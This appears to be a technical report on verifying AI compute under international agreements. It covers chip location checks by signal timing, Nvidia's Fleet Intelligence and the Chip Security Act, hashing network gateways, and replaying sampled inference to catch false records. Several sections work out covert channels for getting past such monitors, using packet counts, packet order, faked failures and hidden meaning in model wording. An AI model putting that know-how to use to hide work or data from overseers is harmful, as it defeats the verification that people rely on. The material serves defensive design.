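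Suppose the United States wants to verify a data centre in China. China would worry that American chips might report more than it had agreed to or stop working in a crisis, while the United States would worry that the maker of Chinese chips had certified false reports. If they built the chips in a joint factory, both sides would need to supervise every stage from design to packaging, and any lapse could undermine confidence in the chips. Ansari also regards sabotage in the supply chain as the more serious threat from states, because a single backdoor could spread through an entire production run. Gloria Z calls the difficulty of auditing hardware the biggest problem for TEEs in AI governance.

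China's cybersecurity regulator has already questioned Nvidia about whether location features could give the United States a way into secure systems, TRT World reported. Nvidia denied that they could. Petrie and colleagues think fully automatic enforcement on the chip is unlikely to be feasible, partly because states would see it as a violation of their sovereignty.

The case for using the chip's own reports is persuasive when a regulator is checking a company in its own country, or when a customer wants evidence of which model version a provider is running. Both sides may already trust the same chip maker, and the party being checked probably cannot sabotage a chip factory. Cankaya's objection is much stronger between rival states, which should rely mainly on I/O records or other evidence from equipment that each side can build and inspect. States could still use attestation as an extra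 obstacle to cheating, as long as a false report would not be enough to hide a violation. For example, they might compare the chip's reports with power readings taken outside the chip.

### Checking where a chip is

Location checks require much less of a chip, which is partly why companies are already introducing them. Governments want them to help curb smuggling. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of advanced AI chips to China, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. GPS is of little use for these checks because its signals are easy to fake and too weak to get through data-centre walls.

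One alternative is to time a signed reply, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains. A trusted *landmark server* at a known place sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs it, and the server measures how long the reply takes. The chip's greatest possible distance from the server is

*d* = *v* × *t* / 2

where *v* is the speed of the signal and *t* is the time for the round trip. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km a second, so a reply after 10 milliseconds means that the chip is at most about 1,000 km away. The true distance will usually be shorter, because cables do not run straight and the chip needs time to sign. A cautious verifier should use the speed of light in a vacuum, which radio signals come close to, and allow for 1,500 km.

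If a chip is supposed to be in Malaysia, a landmark server in Kuala Lumpur could test whether it is in mainland China, whose nearest point is about 2,000 km away. A genuine reply within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is not in mainland China, which is what matters for the export rule. It does not show that the chip is in Malaysia, since Singapore is also within range.

The operator can delay a reply but cannot make the signal travel faster than light, so it can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not nearer. A reply after 30 milliseconds could come from a chip in China, or from one in Malaysia on a slow network. The verifier should repeat the test and keep the shortest time, because congestion only adds delay. If every reply is slow, the result is inconclusive and someone may have to visit the site.

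The check identifies the chip, confirms that it is switched on, and sets an upper limit on its distance from the server. It does not show what the chip is computing or for whom, so the operator reveals far less information than it would with detailed counters.

Estimates of the cost vary, but all are a tiny fraction of what a single large AI data centre costs. Ansari cites an estimate of less than $1 million over several years, using several dozen landmark servers. Transformer reported another, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US research group, of 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. An early demonstration with H100s used Google's existing cloud servers, so much of this expense may be avoidable.

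A chip in storage or without a network connection cannot reply, and the verifier cannot tell from the missing reply whether the chip is broken, waiting to be installed or running offline somewhere else. If 2% of the example facility's GPUs were out of service, 4,000 would not reply, about half the number needed for the forbidden training run. The parties could require every chip to reply once a month and require the operator to show inspectors any that did not. A shorter interval would leave less time to move or misuse a chip but would produce more false alarms.

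A stolen key would defeat the timing test, which establishes how far away the key is and works only if the key is still inside the chip. Someone who had copied the key could use another computer near the landmark server to answer for a chip thousands of kilometres away. The verifier may notice if two machines use the same identity in different places, but not if the smuggled chip stays offline. Giving each chip a separate key limits each theft to one chip, but a thief who stole the maker's certification key could create new identities. Random inspections that match the chips in the racks with their signed replies would help with both silent chips and copied keys.

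### Fleet Intelligence and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia's location checking began as optional software that used the GPU's security functions and the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers. It is now part of Fleet Intelligence. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require *neoclouds* (cloud companies that specialise in AI computing) outside the United States to use the tool. In the statement, quoted in Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*, Nvidia said the tool lets customers "verify the identity and location of their products" for audits by the US export-control agency.

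Nvidia said that Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, half as many as the example facility contains. That figure measures how widely customers have installed the software, not how much smuggling it has prevented. The new requirement doesn't apply to every foreign cloud provider. Nvidia didn't give a start date or the exact method for checking location, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). It also hadn't disclosed any penalties for refusing, according to TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities*.

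The operator installs the software, which sends readings to a cloud service run by Nvidia. According to Nvidia's product description, the service supports the Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations but offers attestation only for the last two. Readings from Hopper chips therefore lack the signed evidence that would make them harder to falsify. These chips include the H100, which vendors in Shenzhen have openly sold despite US export controls.

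Jacobs doubted that Fleet Intelligence could do much against smuggling while it was voluntary, because an operator could decline to use it. Nvidia was already pressing some cloud providers to enrol before the November statement. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* cited a report that providers in the region had to enrol to gain official partner status. A requirement for neoclouds leaves fewer operators free to decline, but it does not reach buyers who obtain chips through shell companies and never declare them. Nvidia also plans to inspect customers' sites after delivery, which could catch chips that leave a declared site.

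Even an accurate location does not show who is using a chip, so enforcing the US Commerce Department's rule on remote access also requires evidence about the data centre's customers.

The Chip Security Act would make such monitoring a legal requirement. On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to include it in the annual defence bill, according to Eastland. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

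The act leaves the method open. Eastland reported that the Commerce Department would have to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring. The March committee text gave the department up to a year and also allowed periodic on-site audits. Rehman objected that "periodic" does not mean random or unannounced, so an operator could prepare for a visit. Nvidia and other companies had earlier argued that chip tracking was untested and possibly infeasible. That argument is harder to defend now that Nvidia requires some customers to use its own tool. If the act becomes law, how useful the evidence is will depend largely on whether the department requires signed replies, timed by servers it trusts, and also carries out unannounced inspections.

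## Recording network traffic without reading it

An AI cluster is useful to its owner only if instructions can get in and results can get out. Both normally travel over a few fibre-optic cables connecting the building to the outside world. A verifier with a complete record of that traffic would have evidence of what the cluster did for anyone outside, without having to trust the chips' own reports.

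A *network tap* copies the traffic on a cable for recording. Financial markets already use taps to monitor traders who may want to hide what they did. Deutsche Börse, the German stock exchange, used 60 devices to capture traffic at its Frankfurt site. But an exchange trusts its own taps and may read what they record. In AI verification, each side distrusts the other's equipment, and the operator doesn't want the verifier to read the traffic.

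*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a "Secure Gateway Device" that sends the verifier only hashes of the traffic. The operator keeps the text and must produce it for an isolated auditing environment if the verifier challenges a hash.

### Why the outside links

Engineers call traffic between a data centre and the outside world *north-south*, and traffic among the machines inside it *east-west*. Cankaya estimates that a group of 256 GPUs serving a model at full speed sends its customers less than 1 gigabit a second. The links that join the same group to others for training can carry about 205,000 gigabits a second. A verifier can therefore have all the north-south traffic recorded, but storing all the east-west traffic would be infeasible.

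Internal links also tolerate much less delay than external ones. GPUs that share a job constantly wait for each other's results, so a delay on their links slows the whole job, whereas a customer won't notice if a reply arrives a hundredth of a second late. External traffic is also easier to interpret because it is largely prompts and replies. Internal links mostly carry arrays of intermediate numbers, which mean little without a record of the model and the step that produced them.

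Traffic inside a data centre can expose work that sends nothing out. For example, the GPUs in a secret training run might exchange updates constantly for months without producing any outside traffic. Cankaya suggests copying the light on every optical link between groups of GPUs and using a switch to select one link at a time at random, so that the taps record about 0.01% of the traffic. The operator could not predict which transfers the taps would record. He estimates that the parts for internal taps would cost roughly 0.2% to 1.5% of the data centre's total cost, compared with less than 0.01% for taps on the outside links.

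Internal taps would still miss some traffic. GPUs in the same rack often communicate over copper, and it is harder to divert part of an electrical signal than part of a beam of light. Google's largest groups of AI chips contain more than 9,000 chips each, so an entire frontier training run could take place within one group without sending traffic over the links between groups.

The parties can choose how much hardware to put behind one gateway. For inference, each gateway could serve a group of a few hundred GPUs, with all their fast links inside the perimeter. If the gateway were the group's only outside connection and had only enough bandwidth for text, it would also act as the bandwidth cap that Scher and Thiergart preferred. A declared training cluster needs a perimeter around all its machines, or taps on its internal links.

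### One request through the gateway

Network software cuts a message into *packets*. Each packet has a payload, which is part of the message, and headers, which contain delivery details such as addresses, port numbers and sequence numbers. When a customer sends a question to the example facility, the following happens:

1. The question arrives encrypted. The operator's front-end server decrypts it and forwards it to the gateway, which stands between that server and the network leading to the GPUs.
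2. A component called the *active warden* rewrites the header fields that a sender could choose freely. It sets padding to zero and replaces port numbers and starting sequence numbers with random values. It also keeps a table of the changes so that the reply can find its way back.
3. The warden holds the packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule.
4. A separate processor hashes the payloads of a group of packets together, which gives one 256-bit hash.
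5. The hash travels to the verifier over its own fibre, and both sides store it.
6. The GPUs produce a reply, which goes through the same treatment on its way out.
7. The operator stores the question and the reply, with a note of which hashes cover them.

In the second step, *traffic normalisation*, the warden removes any message hidden in a packet's headers before the packet leaves. When a data centre opens a connection, its software typically picks one of about 28,000 port numbers, and that choice can convey almost 15 bits. At 1,000 new connections a second, the port numbers alone could carry about 160 megabytes a day. Operators don't usually keep headers, so a later check of the stored text would miss these messages. The hash covers only the payload, which the operator does keep.

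How packets are grouped in the fourth step determines what the operator must produce when challenged. In an example from Cankaya and colleagues, each hash covers 150 packets and each packet carries one token. If one reply has 120 tokens and the next has 70, the first hash covers all of the first reply and the first 30 tokens of the second. If that hash is challenged, the operator must supply both prompts and the parts of both replies that it covers. Larger groups mean fewer hashes to store but more computation to repeat for each challenge.

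Some data centres also encrypt traffic between their own machines. In that case, the gateway would hash the encrypted payload, and the operator would store the keys so that an auditing environment could decrypt the payload later. This doesn't work if a trusted execution environment holds the keys, because it is designed to keep them from the operator. A data centre that adopts the strongest protection for its customers could therefore make its traffic records impossible to check, unless the protected software does some of the checking.

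### How each side checks the other's equipment

The verifier relies on the hashing processor, so it will want to supply that processor itself. The operator then has a foreign device in its building that reads every customer's messages and has an outside network connection.

Cankaya and colleagues address this with *optical splitters*. The simplest kind is two glass fibres fused together so that some of the light passes from one into the other. It contains no electronics, and inspectors can examine it under a microscope. A splitter on the verifier's line gives the operator a copy of everything the hashing processor sends. The operator has the original traffic, so it can compute the hashes itself and compare them with the copy. If the processor sent part of a customer's message in place of a hash, the two would not match.

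A dishonest verifier's processor could send the right hashes and still hide information in their timing or in subtle properties of the light. The hashes therefore pass through a device belonging to the operator, which converts the light into an electrical signal and retransmits it as new light with new timing. Because the operator's device could change the hashes, a second splitter after it returns a copy to the verifier's processor, which can confirm that the copy matches what it sent.

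The operator has another reason to watch the gateway, because all the operator's traffic passes through this equipment and an enemy may have altered it. Cankaya proposes splitters before and after the gateway, so the operator can see whether a message changed on the way. These arrangements let both sides detect a false output, but they don't prevent one. They also avoid his main objection to relying on the GPUs' own reports, which was that it requires a chip both governments trust.

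The warden needs random numbers for the headers, and neither side can be allowed to choose them. Fixed or predictable values would be unsafe, because an outsider who can guess a connection's sequence numbers may be able to take it over. If the operator chose the values, it could use them to send a message, and so could the verifier. The two sides therefore generate each value together:

1. Each side's device picks a random number and sends the other a commitment to it.
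2. Once both have the other's commitment, they reveal their numbers and check them against the commitments.
3. They combine the numbers bit by bit with the exclusive-or operation, which gives 1 where the bits differ and 0 where they match.

If the operator's number is 1011 and the verifier's is 0110, the result is 1101. The result is random as long as at least one side chose its number at random. The commitments stop either side from choosing its number after seeing the other's. A side that dislikes the result could still refuse to reveal its number, but the refusal would be visible, and the parties can limit how often they excuse a refusal as a fault.

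The devices prepare these values in bulk and the warden uses them in strict order, so no packet has to wait for a coin flip. Each side can use its own splitter to check that the warden used the next value on the list.

### What each side learns

The operator sees every bit that reaches the verifier and later learns which hashes the verifier wants to check. The verifier receives the hashes and sees when they arrive. According to Cankaya, the gateway should not send its own timestamps, because the last digits of a precise time could hide a message; both sides can instead note when each hash arrives.

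If every hash covers the same number of packets, the verifier can count hashes to estimate how busy the data centre is. Over a year, these counts would show how fast the operator's business is growing. Producing one hash for all the traffic in each fixed interval would hide the volume, but the work needed to answer a challenge would vary with the traffic.

The verifier might also guess the text behind a hash, as with any predictable record. A model's vocabulary has about 200,000 tokens, so a message whose only unpredictable part is one token has only about 200,000 possible versions. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a specialised chip running at the speed of Bitcoin-mining hardware, 200 trillion hashes a second, could compute about 5 × 10²⁰ hashes in a month. If 1,000 tokens are plausible at each position, that is enough to try about half of all seven-token sequences. They suggest putting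 at least ten tokens in a message, or computing each hash over about 100 packets.

Ten tokens may not be enough, because language is often more predictable than this calculation assumes, and the verifier could use its own model to try likely sentences first. If only 16 tokens were plausible at each position, there would be about 10¹² possible ten-token messages, and the chip could try them all in a hundredth of a second. With 100 tokens, there would be about 10¹²⁰ possible messages. The larger group is much safer, particularly if it mixes replies to many customers, because a stock phrase would then be hashed with other text.

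### Latency, storage and parts

The warden's buffer accounts for most of the delay. Cankaya and colleagues use a 10-millisecond window in their calculations, about a third of the roughly 30 milliseconds they allow for generating a token. A customer reading a streamed reply would experience this delay once in each direction, not for every token, because later tokens are already on their way. An AI agent that makes 1,000 successive calls to outside services would be delayed by about 20 seconds in total.

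Storage costs more than any other part of the design. Services that stream replies often send each token in a separate message with about 200 bytes of packaging. For the example facility, the replies would come to

400,000,000 × 200 bytes = 80 gigabytes a second

before compression. Cankaya and colleagues make the same calculation for 100,000 GPUs and get half as much.

| | Published estimate | Example facility |
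|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 100,000 | 200,000 |
| Tokens a second | 200 million | 400 million |
| Outgoing traffic | 40 GB a second | 80 GB a second |
| Text the operator keeps for a year | 1,260 petabytes | 2,520 petabytes |
| Hashes the verifier keeps for a year, one per packet | 200 petabytes | 400 petabytes |
| Hard drives for the operator's copy | €22.5 million | €45 million |

The last row assumes 28-terabyte drives at €500 each, so the example facility would need 90,000 of them. The drives would cost about half a percent of the $9.3 billion estimate for a data centre of this size. That covers one copy, without servers, electricity or spares. A second copy would use up all of Cankaya's preferred limit of 1% for monitoring.

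Most of this storage holds repetitive packaging. At four bytes a token, the text of the replies would take only about 50 petabytes a year. The operator could rebuild the packaging from agreed rules when it needed to reproduce a hash. Hashing 100 packets at a time would reduce the verifier's share to 4 petabytes.

Prompts could take up more of the archive than the published estimate suggests. Cankaya and colleagues say that the packaging would outweigh prompts by a factor of ten even if prompts contained 20 times as many tokens as replies, but this is true only if a token takes one byte. At four bytes per token, prompts would add 80 bytes to every 200 bytes of packaging, or 40%, and without the packaging they would be by far the largest part of the archive. Cankaya and colleagues call the 20-fold ratio pessimistic, so the operator should measure its own traffic before buying the drives.

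The electronics are cheap. In his note on taps, Cankaya estimates that 200,000 GPUs would send out about 600 gigabits a second, close to the 640 implied by 80 gigabytes a second. He then budgets for 100 times as much, in case a real data centre sends out much more than replies to customers. This would take 150 reprogrammable chips at $5,000 each and 300 optical transceivers at $450 each. The total of $885,000 is about 0.01% of the cost of the data centre, but it excludes engineering, installation and guards.

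At $2 per million tokens, the price Cankaya uses, the example facility would earn about $2.9 million an hour when fully occupied. If a gateway failure stopped all its traffic, 20 minutes of lost sales would exceed the whole parts budget. Duplicate gateways that can take over from each other are therefore well worth the money.

### Hidden channels that remain

The gateway makes it hard to send the results of secret work out of the building. It does much less to stop instructions from getting in, because customers may type anything, including prompts with hidden instructions. The design therefore depends on how much information could still leave unnoticed.

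One possibility is to vary the number of packets. A link of 100 gigabits a second can carry 625,000 packets of 200 bytes in each 10-millisecond window. If the operator could choose any number up to that maximum, each window would convey

log₂(625,000) ≈ 19 bits

or about 1,900 bits a second. The example facility would need seven such links, which together could carry about 13,000 bits a second. Stealing a model with a trillion 16-bit weights this way would take almost 40 years. But at 16 bits a token, it would be enough for about 700,000 messages of 100 tokens a day, close to the covert influence campaign of one million messages considered earlier.

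Packet order could carry much more. Cankaya and colleagues consider it the dominant timing channel because the operator controls all the outgoing connections and could decide the order in which their packets leave. They don't give a figure, but as an illustration, if 1,000 connections each send one packet in a window, the packets can leave in 1,000! orders (1,000 × 999 × 998 and so on), so the choice of order conveys about 8,500 bits. At 100 windows a second, that is about 850,000 bits a second, enough to send out the same model in about seven months.

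The proposed remedy for both is to allow each connection a fixed number of packets per window and have the warden put the connections in a standard order. The operator could then signal only by opening and closing connections. The paper doesn't estimate how much this would reduce capacity, but presumably quiet connections would have to send filler and busy ones would have to wait.

The operator could also fake breakdowns. Meta's training of its Llama 3 model suffered about one unexpected interruption per 50,000 GPU-hours. The example facility runs for 4.8 million GPU-hours a day, so at that rate it would have 96 failures. If a failure cuts off a reply of up to 8,000 tokens, the choice of where to stop conveys at most 13 bits, which gives

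96 × 13 ≈ 1,250 bits a day

A 1,000-token document would take about 13 days to send. This is too slow for a stolen model, but it might be fast enough for the result of secret research.

The estimate treats each failure as one interrupted reply and leaves out software errors. A broken server would interrupt many replies, and which customers lost their connections could also convey information. The parties should therefore measure the normal failure rate before they rely on the figure of about 1 kilobit a day. Cankaya and colleagues suggest screening the records for unusual failure rates and, if that is not enough, having the warden fake some failures to mask the signal. The faked failures would interrupt some customers' replies.

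Routine reports from the machines cause a similar problem. Nobody can recompute a GPU's exact temperature at a past moment, so the last digits of a reading could carry a hidden message even though the gateway has hashed it. Rules have to limit what these reports may contain, for instance by replacing thousands of readings with a rounded summary.

Cankaya guesses that strict formats and ordering could reduce the covert capacity of a 100,000-GPU cluster's outside links to about 100 bits a second. He calls his estimates informed guesses at best, and considers this capacity the most important unknown in deciding whether outside taps alone are enough. The guess can hold only if the verifier also closes a much larger channel, the model's choice of words in its replies. A gateway can record those words but can't detect whether they carry hidden information.

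### A design awaiting hardware

Nobody has yet built and tested the full gateway, but its parts have precedents. Commercial taps handle up to 400 gigabits a second, and researchers at Rice University built a fast active warden from a programmable network switch. However, such wardens are designed for a single owner whom everyone trusts. Cankaya and colleagues' Python simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, roughly 1/16,000 of what the example facility needs. They note that ordinary servers at Google each process 37 gigabits a second, so speed is probably the easier problem.

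Showing that the combination is secure will be harder. Cankaya lists several open questions, including how to install and power the taps securely, and how to raise an alarm that a hostile state can't suppress when the two sides' processors disagree. He would also prefer a warden hardwired into a reprogrammable chip, but nobody has made such a warden. A small team could build a demonstration within a few months, using one inference server, one gateway and one server for checking. This could test the splitters and the coin flip, but it would not show what traffic leaves a real data centre, and both the cost and the covert-capacity estimates depend on that traffic.

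The Glass Perimeter, a simplified version of the architecture, hashes each reply separately, while Cankaya's minimal tap hashes slices of the traffic regardless of where replies begin or end. A hash per reply makes it easy for the verifier to ask to check a particular answer. But the device then needs more complex logic to recognise complete replies, which gives an attacker more to exploit, and short replies are easier to guess from their hashes. Cankaya would leave that logic to the auditing environment and have the operator list which hashes belong to which files. The verifier wouldn't have to trust the list, because a false entry would show up when the operator had to open the records. Cankaya's version is safer for rival states, while a regulator checking a domestic company might accept a more complex device for convenience.

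Amodo Design's *Network Tapping for AI Verification* compares tapping hardware for its effect on signal strength, reliability and delay, according to Cankaya. A splitter that diverts 10% of the light weakens the original signal by about half a decibel, and fast links can tolerate little loss. Citing measurements from Meta's data centres, Cankaya expects even that loss to cause noticeably more failures across a large network. Diverting 5% would weaken the original signal less but give the tap a fainter signal to read. Amodo is still investigating whether splitters work on the fastest links under realistic conditions. Its engineers advised Cankaya on his note, so the two assessments are not fully independent.

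The answer matters most for taps inside the cluster. The loss affects customers' traffic less because the gateway receives each packet and resends it at full strength. If splitters don't work on the fast internal links, a verifier will have to rely more on the gateway, which is useful only if the operator has no other route out of the building.

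## Checking a sample by running it again

The hashes from a gateway let the verifier detect later changes to the operator's records, but the records could have been false from the start. To test them, the verifier can have some of the declared work rerun on other machines and compare the results. The example facility produces far too much text to regenerate all of it, so the verifier has to decide how small a sample is enough.

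### How many records to check

If a fraction *p* of the records is false, a record picked at random is true with probability 1 − *p*, and *k* random picks are all true with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The chance of finding at least one false record is therefore

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

With 3,000 checks and 0.1% of the records false, *P* is 95%. *P* does not depend on the size of the facility, so it is the same whether the 3,000 checks are drawn from a million replies or a billion.

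*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) applies this rule to usage figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models. The average request there had about 5,400 tokens of prompt and 600 of reply. At 200 billion FLOP a token, checking one such request takes 1.2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, and a single GPU from the example facility could check 3,000 of them in two and a half hours. The facility sends out about 58 billion replies of that length a day.

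| Share of replies that are false | False replies a day | Chance that 3,000 checks find one | Checks needed for a 95% chance | GPUs needed to do them in a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 58 million | 95% | 3,000 | 0.1 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 580,000 | 3% | 300,000 | 10 |
| 1 in 10 million | 5,800 | 0.03% | 30 million | 1,040 |

An operator that falsified one reply in ten million for a year would have about a 10% chance of being caught if the verifier checked 3,000 replies a day. The verifier could raise the chance of catching it to 95% in one day by using 0.5% of the facility's computing power for checks. But no sample of practical size will find one forbidden reply among 58 billion.

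If the verifier picks every reply with equal probability, the operator can put its false work into a few very long replies. Picking each reply with probability proportional to its number of tokens removes that advantage.

### Why the operator must commit first

The operator has to commit to all its records before it can know which ones the verifier will check, or it could falsify the rest. The gateway of Cankaya and colleagues meets this condition, because the verifier receives the hashes before it issues any challenges. If the verifier chose the sample itself, it might target a particular customer's records, so the parties could draw the sample with the same two-sided coin flip that the gateway uses.

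*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) applies this order inside a single computation. The operator commits to 163 pieces of one inference by Llama-2-70B, a model with 70 billion weights, and then gives a cryptographic proof for only five of them. Checking the proof took 46 seconds on an ordinary processor without the weights. A single false piece would be among the five only about 3% of the time, so the method works best against an operator that cheats in many pieces or many inferences. The recorded inference took almost 14 hours with its proof, which is far too slow for a commercial service.

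Sampling also can't detect work that the operator never recorded, so all 3,000 checks could pass while 8,000 GPUs in the building trained a secret model.

### Why an honest rerun can differ

For a replay, the operator opens the chosen record inside a protected environment, which loads the committed weights and feeds in the prompt and the recorded reply. At each position, the model scores every possible token. The original server added random noise to those scores, in an amount set by the *temperature*, and chose the token with the highest total. A formula generated the noise from a number called the *seed*, so anyone with the seed can reproduce the noise, and a replay with identical scores must choose the same token.

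The scores may not be identical, because computers round after each addition. Suppose that a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and after the second 4 it still has 1,000. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. GPUs keep more digits but add billions of numbers in parallel, and the order of the additions depends on three things:

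- **Hardware:** the wiring of the chip determines how many products it adds at once. An A100 adds eight, and other generations use different groupings.
- **Software:** each version chooses among many routines, called *kernels*, that divide up the same calculation differently.
- **Batch size:** a server processes several customers' requests together, and the number in the batch affects which kernel the software chooses.

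Batch size causes the most trouble because it changes from moment to moment with demand. When two tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference in their scores can change which one the model picks, and all the text after it may then change too. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, ran one prompt 1,000 times through a large Qwen model with random sampling switched off and got 80 different replies. A replay therefore feeds in the recorded text at every position instead of generating a new reply. This is also faster, because the model can process the whole text at once.

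Cankaya found that these differences are usually predictable. On each of seven types of Nvidia GPU, ten runs of the same prompt gave identical internal numbers. The only unpredictable operation was *atomic addition*, in which parallel parts of a program add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. He found it in certain kernels for compressed weights. Of the models he tested, only Kimi-K2-Thinking gave results that varied between runs, and he traced the cause to such a kernel.

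Other researchers are less optimistic about reproducing runs exactly. *IMMACULATE* (2026), a design for auditing model providers, calls this infeasible and instead proves that a run stayed within an agreed numerical distance of the claimed model. In *Seal, Then Sample*, only 16 of 20 repeated GPU runs matched the first run token for token. An atomic addition somewhere in the software could explain the other four. An operator can't assume that its servers will give repeatable results without testing them.

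To make an exact replay possible, the operator has to log:

- the GPU model;
- the exact weights, in the compressed format it served;
- how it divided the model among GPUs, both for reading prompts and for writing replies;
- all software versions, including its own kernels;
- the batch size at each forward pass;
- the seed, temperature and other settings used to choose tokens.

If a server processes some prompts and generates replies to others in the same pass, the log must also include the length of each sequence. Only the batch sizes, the seeds and these lengths change often. If the example facility ran its GPUs in groups of eight and each pass took 30 milliseconds, two-byte batch sizes would add up to about 144 gigabytes a day, which is as much text as the gateway records in two seconds.

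### Accepting small differences

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) allows for differences between honest runs and measures how large they are. The verifier works out which token it would have chosen with the recorded seed. If the recorded token is the same, it scores zero. Otherwise the score is the gap between the two tokens' totals, so a near tie adds little and a token that the model would hardly ever choose adds a lot. The verifier averages the scores over many tokens and compares the result with honest runs, in which more than 98% of tokens matched.

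They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, which have 8 to 30 billion weights, and collected about a million tokens for each setup. The honest setups used two types of GPU and different ways of dividing the model. The dishonest ones included a wrong seed, a slightly raised temperature and two kinds of compression that a provider might use to save money. The results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three, appear below. They show how well the test separated honest from dishonest batches when it could wrongly flag at most 1% of honest ones. A value of 1 means it always separated them, and 0.5 means it did no better than guessing.

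| Tokens averaged | Wrong seed | Weights cut to 4 bits | Working memory cut to 8 bits | Temperature 1.1, not 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| 300 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| 3,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The test missed the raised temperature because the honest GPUs differed from one another by about as much. When the verifier used the same type of GPU and the same software as the provider, it could detect the raised temperature from a few thousand tokens. The verifier also has to decide which setups count as honest. For this model, Hugging Face's inference program, which is also common, differed from the reference about as much as the compressed working memory did, so Karvonen and colleagues left it out of their main honest group.

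An operator that compresses its model for every customer would be easy to catch, because the 10,000 tokens needed to detect it are only about 17 average replies. Rare violations are much harder to detect this way. If one reply in a thousand comes from a forbidden model, averaging over many replies hides the difference, so the verifier has to judge each reply separately. In a sample of 3,000 replies, it should expect three from the forbidden model and, at a 1% false-alarm rate, about 30 honest replies wrongly flagged. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more real violations.

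The method doesn't slow the operator down. The operator only has to keep the seeds and let the replay use its weights. Karvonen and colleagues did not test *speculative decoding*, a common technique in which a small model proposes tokens and the large one accepts or replaces them. They suggest the server could log which tokens it accepted.

They also tested five public providers of Llama 3.1 8B, collecting about 500,000 tokens from each with the random noise switched off. Two providers' scores were consistent with the precision they advertised, while the other three deviated more. At least two of those three were using an older template for formatting conversations, which probably explained much of the gap. A high score shows that the provider ran something different from the reference, but identifying the difference takes further investigation.

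A second method, which compares the model's internal state instead of its tokens, gives a much quicker answer. The server compresses the internal state at some positions into a short fingerprint, and the replay computes the same fingerprint to check against it. Four tokens were enough to detect 4-bit weights almost perfectly in Qwen3-30B-A3B. Detecting the compressed working memory with high reliability took less than half a byte per token when the GPUs matched, but about 7 bytes when the provider used A100s and the verifier H200s. At 7 bytes per token, the example facility would add 2.8 gigabytes a second to the 80 it already records. However, a fingerprint shows only that the model processed the text, not that it generated it. An operator could write any text, run it through the approved model and record a valid fingerprint, so the verifier still needs the token test.

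### Demanding an exact match

Cankaya would remove the tolerance. If the operator logs everything on the list, a replay has to reproduce the original run's internal numbers bit for bit, and the verifier can treat any mismatch as a false record or a fault. Instead of storing these numbers, the operator can hash a single set from the last layer at the end of a long text, because an earlier change in the calculation would almost certainly alter that set.

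The replay can run on GPUs of the same type, or on ordinary processors that imitate every rounding step. Cankaya wrote such an emulator for Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-weight model. It reproduced all 71 million numbers that he compared on an A100 from the part of the model that relates tokens to one another. For the other main part, its results exactly matched those of an open library of kernels on four types of GPU. It also matched complete passes through the model on an A100, but only for texts of up to 250 tokens. On an H100, the software used a closed Nvidia kernel for very short texts, and 38% of that kernel's results for one operation differed from the emulator's.

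Honest runs caused no false alarms in the conditions that the emulator covers. Cankaya did not test it against an operator trying to cheat. He also did not emulate a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its weights for each token and is the design that most frontier developers use. He argues that these models need no new kinds of arithmetic, and repeated runs of several of them on real GPUs matched exactly.

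Exact replay could expose work slipped in beside declared requests. If an operator adds a secret request to a batch of 64 but still reports 64, the numbers for the other requests may come out differently. This difference can be detected only if the replay runs on the same type of GPU or on the emulator. On a different type, the ordinary differences between chips were about as large as the effect of batch size and hid it completely, although a change of compression format still stood out by a factor of more than 20. Even on matching GPUs, batch size stopped affecting how the model processed prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens. The average prompt in the OpenRouter figures is longer than that, so hidden work could often leave no trace while the server processes prompts.

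Exact replay also takes the verifier more computation. Processing a finished reply in one pass is three to five times faster than generating it token by token, but it adds numbers in a different order. To match the original, the replay has to repeat each step at the original batch size. Cankaya therefore plans to replay whole batches, and counts 50 batches of 64 requests as 3,200 separate checks, which would detect a false rate of 0.1% with 96% probability. This calculation holds only if false records are scattered across batches. If the operator confined them to whole batches, the verifier would have only 50 independent checks, and the detection probability would fall to about 5%. The verifier could fix this by replaying 3,000 batches. At the example facility's speed, that would take about 160 GPU-hours, a tiny share of the 4.8 million the facility supplies each day.

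### Whether exactness is free

In his paper's title, Cankaya promises verification without performance tradeoffs, but he did not measure throughput. He argues that nothing slows down because the operator runs its usual software and only adds a small log. This is convincing for operators whose kernels contain no atomic additions. Others would have to replace some kernels, and the effect on performance would depend on which ones.

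A stricter approach is to make the software always add numbers in the same order. Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, built a library that gives identical results on different types of GPU. Thinking Machines Lab and the Chinese developer DeepSeek wrote kernels whose results don't depend on batch size, and DeepSeek uses them in its V4 models. Cankaya cites measurements for both the library and the kernels.

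| Way of getting exact results | Reported slowdown | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
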